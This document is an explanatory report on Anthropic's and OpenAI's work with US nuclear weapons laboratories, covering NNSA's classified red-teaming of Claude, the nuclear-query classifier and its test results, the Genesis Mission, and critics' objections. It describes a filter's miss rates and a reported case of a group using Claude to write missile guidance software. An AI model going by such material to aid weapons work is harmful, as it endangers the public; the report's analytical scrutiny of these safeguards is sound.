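# Nuclear policy experts' criticism of AI companies working with nuclear weapons laboratories

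## What do AI companies do for the nuclear weapons laboratories, and who objects?

Since 2024 the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI have worked with the US government laboratories that design and maintain nuclear weapons. Government specialists have tested whether Anthropic's models would help someone build a bomb, and both companies have supplied models to laboratory scientists. Arms control specialists, watchdog groups near the laboratories and some AI researchers have criticised this work or the wider push to bring AI into nuclear affairs. Some doubt the safety testing, some oppose using AI in warhead research, and many worry about AI in the systems that would warn of an attack or carry a launch order.

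The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous part of the Department of Energy, maintains the nuclear stockpile and works against the spread of nuclear weapons. It oversees three weapons laboratories: Los Alamos in New Mexico, Lawrence Livermore in California, and Sandia, based mainly in Albuquerque. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992 and has carried out none since. The laboratories instead use simulation and experiment to keep warheads safe and reliable, a practice called stockpile stewardship. At Los Alamos, for instance, giant x-ray machines film mock warhead materials as they implode. Scientists also use records of the old tests to judge how an ageing weapon would behave.

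The laboratories design new weapons as well as maintain existing ones. Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* that NNSA asked Congress for $27.4 billion for weapons activities in fiscal 2027, up from $24.2 billion the year before. The request includes $499 million for a programme to design, prototype and deliver new weapons faster. Much of the criticism of AI at the laboratories concerns the possibility that a tool that helps a scientist understand an old warhead may also help design a new one.

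### The company agreements

Anthropic's work with NNSA came first. In April 2024 the agency's specialists began red-teaming the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model, which means they tried to make it produce harmful output, in this case information useful for a weapon. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* made the work public that November. The tests, which later included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, took place in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed this was a first for a frontier model. The company did not disclose the findings, citing the sensitivity of the subject. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* announced a nuclear classifier, built with NNSA and the Energy Department's laboratories, that flags conversations in which a user seems to want help with nuclear weapons.

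OpenAI had already worked with Los Alamos on tests of biological risk when it announced a much broader agreement on 30 January 2025. In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), OpenAI said it would install one of its o-series models, which reason through a problem before answering, on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that researchers from all three weapons laboratories would share. OpenAI said the laboratories host about 15,000 scientists, but did not say that all of them would use the model.

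OpenAI and Los Alamos described the deal rather differently on the day it was announced. OpenAI listed disease, energy, cybersecurity and basic physics among the uses. It described the laboratories' nuclear programme as "reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons worldwide", and promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" in that area. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) put national security research first and said that Venado would move to a classified network. The move was under way by May. On 28 August Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 was running on the classified machine. It said researchers there would study subjects including the ageing of plutonium, a central question in stockpile stewardship.

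The fullest public account of what followed is Joshua Keating's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, published by Vox in April 2026 after he visited Los Alamos. In May 2025 OpenAI staff, with an armed escort, brought the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) to the laboratory in locked metal briefcases. The laboratory's computers are not connected to the wider internet, but scientists can ask the model questions from their desktops much as the public does. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, was surprised by "how fast people became dependent on it".

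Grider told Keating that the laboratory can give a simulated weapon a chosen defect and then "blow it up 1000 different ways". But laboratories were running weapons simulations long before they had chatbots, and the public accounts don't establish how much weapons work now uses OpenAI's model. Mike Lang, director of the laboratory's National Security AI Office, described aims beyond checking old warheads. Lang suggested that AI analysis of the classified data might point to a high explosive less likely to go off by accident, or to weapon components that are cheaper and easier to manufacture.

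Anthropic also has a tie to weapons research, separate from its testing work. On 9 July 2025 it announced that Lawrence Livermore would make Claude available to the lab's entire staff of about 10,000. Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise to empower scientists* (2025) lists nuclear deterrence first among the research fields the deployment would support.

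The two companies' positions have since diverged. In April 2026 scientists at all three laboratories were using OpenAI's model, and Los Alamos was planning two more supercomputers built for AI, one of them for weapons research. On 27 February 2026 President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products during a dispute over the company's limits on military use. Claude was still available across Livermore at the time, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). A week later an NNSA spokesperson told Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. The outcome of that review does not appear to be public, so it is unclear in late 2026 whether Livermore still uses Claude or whether NNSA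 still tests it.

### The Genesis Mission

Alongside individual contracts, there is now a much larger government programme, the Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order in November 2025. Under it, the Energy Department is to join federal supercomputers, experimental facilities and scientific data in a single AI platform. Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) quotes the department's stated aim of doubling the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. One week after the order, NNSA asked industry for "transformational AI capabilities" (NNSA, 2025). A consortium of private companies, universities and the laboratories followed in February 2026 (Exchange Monitor, *DOE launches Genesis consortium*, 2026).

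That month the department also published 26 problems for the programme to solve. Most concern civilian subjects such as fusion, the electricity grid and critical minerals. Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* counts seven on nuclear weapons and national security. Eight would be an equally reasonable count, because the list in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* has a separate entry on materials for "strategic deterrence" that also belongs to NNSA.

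| Subject of the challenge | What the AI would do |
|---|---|
| Emergency response | Combine radiation sensors, simulations and intelligence reports, to cut the time between detection and response from days to hours |
| Forensics | Analyse recovered nuclear material or debris and infer where it came from |
| Nonproliferation | Search satellite images, sensor readings and government data for signs of smuggling or secret weapons work |
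| Old records | Turn eight decades of paper, photographs and drawings, including classified test results, into data that simulations can use |
| Experiments | Schedule and steer experiments at crowded NNSA facilities and analyse the results as they arrive |
| Safety and production planning | Read safety requirements, draft safety analyses and write work plans, to cut planning and documentation time by more than half |
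| Warhead design and production | Model design and manufacturing together, so that designers and factories spend less time passing plans back and forth |
| Materials (the eighth) | Invent and test methods of purifying plutonium and give scientists the best options, in days where the process now takes months |

The first three would help the government find or trace nuclear threats. The others serve the US arsenal. In the most ambitious entry, on design and production, the department promises new weapons systems "in a fraction of the traditional time and cost" and "a revolution in weapons design and production". For most of the eight, the department also calls for safeguards such as human approval, expert review or audit logs.

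None of the eight entries names an AI company. OpenAI's model on Venado could clearly serve several of them, but the list does not show that it does. An objection to Genesis is also not necessarily an objection to OpenAI's or Anthropic's contracts.

Some of the work has already produced a flight test vehicle, Aires Tide, which NNSA (2026) announced in June 2026. NNSA developed it with AI and 3D printing and presented it as the first tangible demonstration of the Genesis platform. The following month the White House announced plans to invest $5 billion in Genesis and selected 278 projects. According to Exchange Monitor's *White House announces $5 billion in federal investments to Genesis Mission*, the plans include a joint effort by the Pentagon and NNSA to use AI to shorten design, testing and certification.

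### Three kinds of work, and the critics of each

People debating "AI and nuclear weapons" in public often conflate three activities that carry different risks. The first is testing commercial models for proliferation risk, as NNSA did with Claude, out of concern that a member of the public could learn something dangerous from a chatbot. The second is weapons science, in which laboratory staff with security clearances use a model as a research tool. The third is the use of AI in nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack, advise leaders and carry orders to nuclear forces. The military runs most of that system, and neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos mentioned it when they announced their agreement.

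Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University, told Scientific American that possible uses range from the harmless, such as running a grammar checker over a nuclear policy memo, to letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons. He said nobody in the US government is proposing the latter. The Genesis challenges fall between these extremes.

Both critics and those who reply to them sometimes confuse these activities. "They think we're building Skynet", Bob Webster, the deputy director of weapons at Los Alamos, complained to Vox, referring to the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. His reply addresses the fear that machines will take control of weapons, but not the objection to faster warhead design.

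The Energy Department wants its emergency response system to strengthen deterrence by "embedding AI into critical decision loops", and it says faster forensics would make American retaliation more credible. Neither project would give AI any part in launching a weapon, but both could shape what a president believes about who attacked and with what. Lin sees a particular danger in using AI to evaluate attacks, because many people treat it as "an oracle that can tell you truth".

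The most direct critic of the testing of models is Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the power of large AI companies. Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls Anthropic's promise that Claude will not help build a bomb "security theater" in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear weapon*. The objection concerns the nuclear classifier and the claims made for it, and does not address whether Livermore's scientists should use Claude.

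The sharpest opposition to weapons science comes from groups near the laboratories. Tri-Valley CAREs, a watchdog organisation that monitors Livermore, points out that about 89 per cent of the laboratory's requested budget for fiscal 2027 is for nuclear weapons activities. It argues that even Genesis projects in basic science may strengthen the staff, facilities and computing behind that work. Livermore is to lead 10 of the first-phase projects and join 19 more. Before they go ahead, the group wants the government to disclose their funding, the companies taking part and any links to weapons programmes. It fears that AI will speed up weapons work while public scrutiny stays as limited as it is now. The group criticises Genesis and the laboratory's use of AI, but does not name OpenAI or Anthropic in its statement.

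The Los Alamos Study Group, based near Los Alamos, makes the related complaint that NNSA intends to use AI at every stage of warhead design and production. It adds that Los Alamos and Livermore have both reported a twentyfold increase in the speed of their design calculations. This won't necessarily speed up the delivery of new warheads by the same amount, because NNSA still has to manufacture them and, by the group's own account, officials name the workforce as their greatest obstacle.

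The best-known arms control organisations mostly address command and control. The Arms Control Association is a Washington group that promotes agreements to limit weapons and publishes the magazine *Arms Control Today*. It set out its position in *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026), in which its executive director, Daryl Kimball, writes that nuclear-armed states are rapidly bringing AI into their nuclear operations. He calls it necessary but "woefully insufficient" to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person, not a machine, must authorise any use of nuclear weapons. Keating explained in a July 2026 interview, *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026), that a human decision offers less reassurance if everything the human knows about the crisis has come from an AI system.

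Scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, helped to found two other institutions in the same tradition: the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine on threats to human survival, and the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation that tracks nuclear arsenals. Much of what writers at both have written about AI and nuclear risk also concerns warning systems and decisions to use weapons.

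These three institutions have published little direct criticism of the laboratory agreements. *Arms Control Today* ran an article on faster warhead design in May 2026, but it does not mention AI. A month earlier, the magazine ran *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (Liang, 2026), a short news item that covers Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department but not the company's work for NNSA or Livermore. Specialists may well have unpublished objections to the laboratory agreements, but Kimball's warnings about command and control cannot be counted as such objections.

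Some critics also have direct contact with people at the companies. In July 2026 Kimball sat on a panel at the Vatican with Jason Pruet of OpenAI, moderated by John Mecklin of the *Bulletin*. Pruet directed Los Alamos's National Security AI Office when the laboratory signed its agreement with OpenAI. The meeting produced the Rome Declaration, an appeal on AI and nuclear weapons that calls on both AI developers and governments to act.

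## Do the claimed nuclear-security benefits hold up?

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that their work with the government reduces nuclear danger, but Anthropic offers much more evidence. It has published test results for the nuclear classifier and described how the classifier was built. OpenAI has said that its models will support efforts to reduce the risk of nuclear war, but has published little to show how.

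### Why a company would need NNSA

The case for cooperation rests partly on an unusual rule in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it and whatever sources they used. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* gives two examples of how far the rule reaches. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information, and the government classified his work. In 1979 the Energy Department sued to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb that Howard Morland had written from interviews and public material. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it brought together concepts that nobody had published together before, and a judge granted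 a preliminary injunction.

Zhang and Henderson conclude that a model could well break the same law by piecing together bomb instructions from public sources. A company testing whether its model could do this might therefore produce secret data. An honest safety test would not obviously be a crime, because the criminal penalties they describe require intent to injure the United States or reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. A tester also has to know whether a model's answer is correct to judge whether it is dangerous, and the people who know that mostly work for the government or hold its clearances. Marina Favaro, who led national security policy at Anthropic, told Axios in 2024 that the government has "unique expertise" for such evaluations.

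This is a good argument for involving NNSA in the tests, but it doesn't show that the tests, or the filter developed from them, have made a nuclear weapon harder to get.

### How Anthropic and NNSA built the filter

Anthropic first prepared Claude for government use through its partnership with Amazon's cloud business. NNSA staff then spent about a year on the top secret red-teaming. NNSA used what they learned to draw up a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read, and Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories.

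NNSA could not share secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts. Anthropic generated hundreds of these, some harmful and some benign, from examples NNSA provided. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the expected labels. Anthropic made changes in response and repeated the cycle.

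The classifier was already monitoring a percentage of real Claude traffic by the time of the announcement, which Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) covered on 21 August 2025. Anthropic also promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar filters with NNSA. Much of the possible benefit depends on that offer, because Anthropic's classifier covers only Claude.

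### What the test results show

Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8 per cent of weapons queries, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. Since there were no false alarms, every error was a missed weapons query. These misses were 5.2 per cent of the weapons queries and 3.8 per cent of all prompts, so weapons queries made up about 73 per cent of the test set (3.8 ÷ 5.2). They make up a far smaller share of real traffic, where Anthropic itself calls nuclear conversations rare.

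The test therefore gives more information about missed weapons queries than about false alarms. Anthropic gives the size of the set only as "hundreds". If it was 300, about 80 prompts would have been benign, and the classifier would have labelled all of them correctly. But a classifier that wrongly flags 3.7 per cent of benign conversations would have about a one in twenty chance of doing the same, so by the usual statistical standard the result cannot rule out a false-alarm rate that high. If the set had 900 prompts, the upper limit would be about 1.2 per cent.

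False-alarm rates this small still matter when weapons-related requests are rare. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a service has one million conversations, ten of which seek help with a nuclear weapon. At the detection rate Anthropic reported, the filter would catch nine or ten of them. The number of innocent people it also flagged would depend almost entirely on the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate (invented example) | Innocent conversations flagged | Share of flags that are genuine |
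|---|---|---|
| 0.01 per cent | 100 | About 1 in 12 |
| 0.1 per cent | 1,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| 1 per cent | 10,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 3.7 per cent | 37,000 | About 1 in 3,900 |

Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, because in the same example a filter that never flagged anything would be right 99.999 per cent of the time.

Once in use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news, after events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons. Anthropic found that a further step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. This is a sensible response to the problem in the table, because many false alarms from a first filter are acceptable if a later check removes them. But Anthropic did not publish how many real conversations the classifier had flagged or how many of those flags were correct.

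In the one example Anthropic gave of a correct detection in use, the classifier caught deliberately worrying prompts from the company's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is useful evidence because the testers could not have adapted their prompts to the classifier, but it doesn't show that the classifier has ever stopped a person who wanted a weapon.

It is also unclear how accurate the classifier would be on new queries, despite its 94.8 per cent score. Anthropic refined its approach between rounds of testing, and did not say whether the final test used different prompts from the earlier rounds. If the prompts were similar, the classifier would probably do worse on unfamiliar ones. Anthropic called the results preliminary.

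### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute doubts that the exercise could have worked even with perfect scores. Her objection to the classifier appeared in an October 2025 article by Matthew Gault for the magazine WIRED. Based on the summary from AI Now Institute, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A language model is only as good as its training data.
2. If that data contained no nuclear secrets, Claude has none to reveal.
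3. NNSA's probing of Claude therefore could not show what a filter needs to catch.
4. A filter that rests on such probing is beside the point, and promises based on it are theatre.

Khlaaf is right that a clean result from red-teaming would be ambiguous. If specialists question a model and get nothing dangerous out of it, its safeguards may have worked, or it may lack the dangerous knowledge. Anthropic has not said what NNSA found, so outsiders cannot tell whether the result was clean.

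The argument that the filter fails because the model doesn't know nuclear secrets is weaker. NNSA's specialists wrote the indicators, and they know the secrets even if Claude does not. A model can recognise a request for help with a weapon without being able to provide that help. However, NNSA had to leave out of its list anything too secret for Anthropic's staff to see, and outsiders cannot judge how much this weakened the filter.

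The remaining claim is that the filter is moot because Claude knows nothing worth hiding. Claude's training data may well have contained no secrets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, lists the training sources as public internet text, other public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. But Phillips and Morland had no access to secrets either, and the government still considered what they put together dangerous.

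The idea that models cannot go beyond their training data is also less plausible now. Allison and Herzog (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that large models can produce new mathematical proofs and chemical reaction mechanisms. They argue that companies have a commercial reason to make general models good at all of science, and that some competence relevant to weapons is a by-product. They are particularly concerned that a model trained on open literature might supply some tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that specialists normally pass on by working together.

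Evidence from 2026 supports part of this. In September Anthropic judged that its new model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. That undercuts any general rule that a model without secret training data must be harmless. *Using AI for Weapons Development* (Schneier, 2026), published the same month, quotes an Anthropic report on a group in northern Yemen that had used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance and control software for missiles. One of the group's projects was a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 kilometres. The stated goal does not show that the group had a working missile, and the passage does not mention nuclear warheads, but it does show people using a commercial model to do specialist jobs in a weapons programme.

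Neither case shows that a public model can give meaningful help with a nuclear weapon. The September system card's contents list has sections on chemical and biological risks and on cyber attacks, but none on nuclear risks. The summary of Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* reports that developers and government institutes treat cyber, biological and chemical attacks as credible, and does not mention nuclear attacks. Nuclear attacks differ because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which no chatbot can supply.

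### Who is the filter meant to stop?

Oliver Stephenson, an AI specialist at the Federation of American Scientists, said in Gault's article that some precaution was prudent, but he wanted Anthropic to state who it expects to misuse Claude and how that would bring them closer to a weapon. Like Khlaaf, he was discussing the classifier, not OpenAI's work at Los Alamos.

Anthropic's answer to the doubters is essentially that it is preparing for better models. In its announcement, it argues that developers need to watch whether models can provide dangerous technical knowledge as the models become more capable. That is a fair reason to start early, and it seems more persuasive now than it did in August 2025, but it leaves unclear whether the danger is a terrorist, a spy or a government.

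Nonproliferation specialists Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that a "bomb in a cave", built by terrorists or a technically weak state with help from AI, is a legitimate worry but should not dominate the discussion. The builders would still need nuclear material, precision manufacturing, a means of delivery and much else. Shaw and colleagues suggest that AI could eventually do more for technically advanced countries that are stuck at particular steps toward a weapon. If so, the filter may be of limited use against either group, because terrorists lack much more than information and a capable government has its own scientists and need not rely on an American chatbot.

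Allison and Herzog tried to work out how faster AI progress would affect the second group. They score proliferators' ability to hide a weapons programme (P) and the rest of the world's ability to find one (D). The gap, P − D, determines the chance of detection. D starts at 50 and improves in occasional jumps, while P starts at 20 and improves continuously up to a ceiling. The model assumes a 5 per cent chance each year that some state starts a secret programme.

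If the tools for proliferation double in power every three years, the chance of at least one undetected programme within a decade is 16 per cent. If they double every seven months, the chance is 33 per cent, or 76 per cent if easier concealment also leads more states to try. A large, early investment in detection almost eliminates the risk in the slow case but barely changes the 33 per cent risk in the fast case.

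Allison and Herzog chose these starting values as plausible assumptions and say that the model is not a forecast, so the percentages deserve little weight. Their conclusion is more useful. They argue that better sensors won't suffice if AI improves fast enough, and that governments would gain more from controlling access to models or reducing states' reasons to want a bomb. That supports safeguards at AI companies in general, of which a chatbot filter is a small part. They acknowledge that states may struggle to absorb AI into their weapons programmes, as they struggled with earlier technologies, but find this more optimistic view less convincing for AI because general-purpose models are already so widespread.

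On the testing itself, Herzog and several colleagues are closer to Anthropic than to Khlaaf. In *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, published in the *Bulletin*, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) write that companies may be the first to notice a new capability, but that weapons experts must judge when it creates a concrete risk. Anthropic and NNSA divide the work in almost the same way. In a related statement of principles, *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) call on developers to assess such capabilities before they release a model.

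Herzog and colleagues support the method, but they don't endorse the classifier or any company's contract. They also complain that AI companies have often stopped short of restricting models that make them money. They want a standing forum where developers and outside experts decide together which capabilities need limits, which would go well beyond a series of private arrangements with one agency.

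### OpenAI's claim about nuclear war

OpenAI's statement about reducing the risk of nuclear war described the laboratories' mission more than a verifiable result. There appears to be no public evidence that OpenAI's models have made nuclear war less likely.

The known uses at Los Alamos mostly concern the condition of American warheads. The plutonium research could help with stockpile stewardship, but the laboratories managed that for decades without language models. The safer explosive that Mike Lang described would be a real gain, but it was still only a goal. Nobody can measure the probability of nuclear war directly, so OpenAI would need to offer more concrete evidence, such as a smuggling network that its model helped to expose.

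Supporters could look for such benefits in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a November 2025 study from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 specialists, including the director of Lawrence Livermore and a former head of NNSA. They sorted the opportunities into three groups: more reliable warning of attack; nuclear forces that can better withstand attack, along with weaker incentives for an arms race; and better tools for arms control, nonproliferation and threat reduction. They also identified three risks, including the spread of nuclear weapons. The study reports a range of opinions rather than a consensus, and it covers commercial technology broadly, from satellites to smartphones, without assessing OpenAI's agreement.

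The evidence behind these opportunities is uneven. Several interviewees hoped that AI could improve warning of an attack by combining data from more sensors and reducing false alarms. But there has never been a large-scale nuclear attack to learn from, so developers would have to train such a system on artificial data, which one interviewee said should be done with great care. Anthropic had trouble with artificial data even for its far simpler classifier. The artificial prompts did not prepare the classifier for an ordinary surge of interest in the news, and Anthropic could discover and correct this only because it had real conversations to compare them with.

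The hope for arms race stability is more speculative. One interviewee imagined a fully digital weapons complex, and another thought that fast, cheap production might push adversaries to negotiate. Neither gave an example of this working. Such production might equally push adversaries to build more.

The evidence is strongest for detection. In 2019 and 2020 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, a research group that investigates illicit networks, used machine learning to search trade records for signs of nuclear smuggling. The method saved analysts hundreds of hours and identified twice as many potentially high-risk traders as earlier manual work. It searched more than four million records and produced 50 new leads for people to examine. Allison and Herzog also cite the organisation preparing to enforce the global ban on nuclear testing, which uses machine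 learning to tell earthquakes from nuclear explosions.

These are real gains for nuclear security, and the Genesis challenges on forensics and nonproliferation are meant to produce more. But the smuggling study predates ChatGPT and used public data, so it needed neither a commercial chatbot nor access to a weapons laboratory. OpenAI's models may be better at such work, particularly with classified records, but someone would have to compare them with analysts' existing tools to show that.

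## Who can check this work, and who sets its limits?

Outsiders could not easily make that comparison at a weapons laboratory because much of the data is classified. Secrecy also makes it hard for people who live nearby to judge whether the work is safe. The AI companies may know little about how laboratory staff use their models, which weakens any limits the companies try to set.

### What can the public see at Livermore?

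In its analysis of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's part in the Genesis Mission, the watchdog group Tri-Valley CAREs makes a detailed argument about secrecy. The group infers from the laboratory's budget, most of which is for weapons, that most of the laboratory's AI work relates to weapons too. That is plausible, but the budget share can't prove it. The group also describes the projects Livermore leads mainly as work in fields close to weapons research, such as nuclear physics, laser experiments and the manufacture of fusion targets. The laboratory's *AI at LLNL* adds Earth systems science and biology to the list.

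Some weapons research does overlap with energy research. The National Ignition Facility, Livermore's giant laser, creates temperatures and densities like those inside an exploding nuclear weapon, and scientists also use it to study fusion energy. A better model of its experiments could help with both. Tri-Valley CAREs says that when Livermore announced its projects in July 2026, it did not disclose which facilities the projects would use or how they would affect energy, water and hazardous waste.

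The group worries most about oversight. Residents and outside experts normally follow a nuclear site through its documents, such as environmental reviews, safety analyses, cleanup reports and meeting minutes. They can look up which accidents the laboratory planned for and challenge its assumptions. But if staff use AI to help reach a decision, the reasons may lie in classified datasets, a company's proprietary software or model outputs that never leave an internal system, and normal public review does not cover any of these. A safety analysis might look the same as before, but its readers would be unable to find out where its conclusions came from.

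Tri-Valley CAREs warns that a faulty AI summary, though perhaps merely annoying in an office, could put workers at risk in a building that contains radioactive material or high explosives. If the summary omits a hazard or misstates a requirement, it could affect what protective equipment they wear and whether a dangerous job goes ahead. The group also worries about software that schedules experiments without allowing for maintenance or staffing, or that misreads a change in the wind during an accidental release.

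The group cites no accident or near miss of this kind at Livermore. But the Genesis challenges include drafting safety analyses with AI, so the example isn't far-fetched. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) raises a related concern about using generative AI to speed up the licensing and commissioning of civil and military nuclear facilities. It criticizes the weakening of nuclear safety regulation, not any company's contract with a weapons laboratory.

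AI can also catch mistakes. Livermore has developed a camera system that measures 3D-printed parts layer by layer and may find a flaw before the part leaves the printer. Engineers can test such a system on parts with known flaws. A safety summary is harder to test because someone has to read the original documents to know what it left out, which uses up much of the time the summary saved.

The laboratory's general answer is that people remain in charge. It says it emphasises "trust, validation and responsible use", and describes AI agents that run complex computing jobs while experts stay involved in critical decisions. Tri-Valley CAREs acknowledges these commitments but finds them too vague. It wants clear standards for when staff may use AI, independent verification, a record of the uncertainties, and accountability when a recommendation proves wrong. In a letter to a local newspaper that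 the group republished (*Letter to the Editor*), Ziomek goes further and demands an independent safety review of every high-risk decision.

Much of this seems compatible with secrecy. A reviewer with a security clearance could check an AI-assisted safety analysis without publishing anything about warheads. Many of the group's other questions, such as those about electricity, water and new buildings, need not involve weapon design.

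### Do the companies receive nuclear secrets?

There are good reasons to keep some of the work secret. Old test records could help another country build a bomb, and a full list of the indicators behind the nuclear classifier would show people which words to avoid. The idea of testing in secret came from the government as well as Anthropic. In October 2024, President Biden called on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings, Axios reported.

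In the WIRED article on the classifier, Heidy Khlaaf asked whether largely unregulated private companies should have access to the sensitive national security data that this cooperation may expose to them. This objection is separate from her doubts about whether the classifier works, and it would apply even if the classifier worked perfectly.

Public evidence suggests that the companies supply models to the government more than the government supplies secrets to them. The classifier relied on artificial prompts and on indicators that NNSA wrote for Anthropic's staff to read. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's model on isolated computers, so scientists can give it classified material without sending that material to the company.

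The best evidence on Claude comes from the lawsuit that followed Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot see the prompts that the Pentagon enters into Claude Gov, the version for national security users, or the risk scores that a monitoring program gives those prompts. These findings concern the Pentagon's systems and do not necessarily apply to Claude for Enterprise, the service that Livermore announced.

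No public evidence shows that OpenAI or Anthropic has trained a commercial model on classified nuclear data. That doesn't fully answer Khlaaf's criticism, because OpenAI has promised the laboratories advice from researchers with security clearances, who may well see secrets in their work. The Genesis Mission is also to digitise old weapons records, some of them classified, which might help to train a model. If they were used that way, the Energy Department would have to decide whether a company could work on the model or keep anything it had learned.

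The phrase "largely unregulated" also needs qualifying, because AI companies face few rules in general but the law on nuclear secrets is strict. Zhang and Henderson explain that the energy secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can subpoena a developer to evaluate its model's outputs if either suspects that the model is disclosing sensitive nuclear information. This power protects the secrets but doesn't let anyone inspect how the company is run more generally.

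A company can also endanger secrets without misusing them. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warns in *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* that the laboratory partnerships will move sensitive data among more organisations, some with weaker security than others. Using an isolated computer such as Venado partly addresses this risk, but someone still has to bring each new model in from outside.

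### What limits have the companies set?

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited weapons development and military use. That month the company removed the general ban on military use but kept a rule against using its services to develop or use weapons. It announced the Los Alamos agreement a year later. The announcement does not explain how the rule applies at a laboratory whose scientists design weapons.

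OpenAI called nuclear security a "highly consequential" use and said it was critical that the company support it. It did not say who would carry out its promised review of use cases, what criteria they would apply or whether OpenAI could refuse a request. It also does not appear to have published any examples of uses it approved or turned down. Without these details, the public cannot judge whether the review is rigorous.

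OpenAI would also have trouble enforcing a refusal. If the model runs on an isolated classified machine, the company presumably learns how scientists use the model only when the laboratory tells it. OpenAI's cleared researchers might discover more, but they could not easily tell the public. Anthropic had the same problem at the Pentagon. Lin found that its usage policy was purely contractual and that the company had no technical means of enforcing it.

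The companies' arrival at the laboratories also blurs the line between civilian science and weapons work. That line was never very sharp, since the same buildings and staff have long served both, but the change at Los Alamos was unusually quick. OpenAI described Venado in its announcement as a machine designed for breakthroughs in materials science, renewable energy and astrophysics, and within months the laboratory was moving it to a classified network. A general-purpose model makes the separation harder still, because the same product can be used for disease research and warhead design, and a company that wants to support only the first has to restrict what people at the laboratory do with it.

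### Anthropic's dispute with the government

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Neither restricted warhead research, but the second was relevant to decisions to use nuclear weapons. Salem reported that Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use its technology to employ weapons, "nuclear or conventional", without human involvement.

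The Pentagon and Anthropic came to disagree about what they had said to each other. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, described a conversation in early December between Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Michael asked whether the military could use Anthropic's models to stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States, and Amodei's answer outraged him. In a Washington Post story republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a defence official placed the exchange in January and described an intercontinental ballistic missile.

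The official, quoted by Futurism, said Amodei's answer amounted to "You could call us and we'd work it out". In a later court declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call in real time for an exception to one of the company's limits. But a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic agreed that month to let the government use its systems for missile defence, according to *Anthropic offered Pentagon the ability to use AI systems for missile defense* on latestnewstodays.pages.dev, apparently a copy of an NBC News report. If so, the military would not have needed to call. The public evidence doesn't show which account is right.

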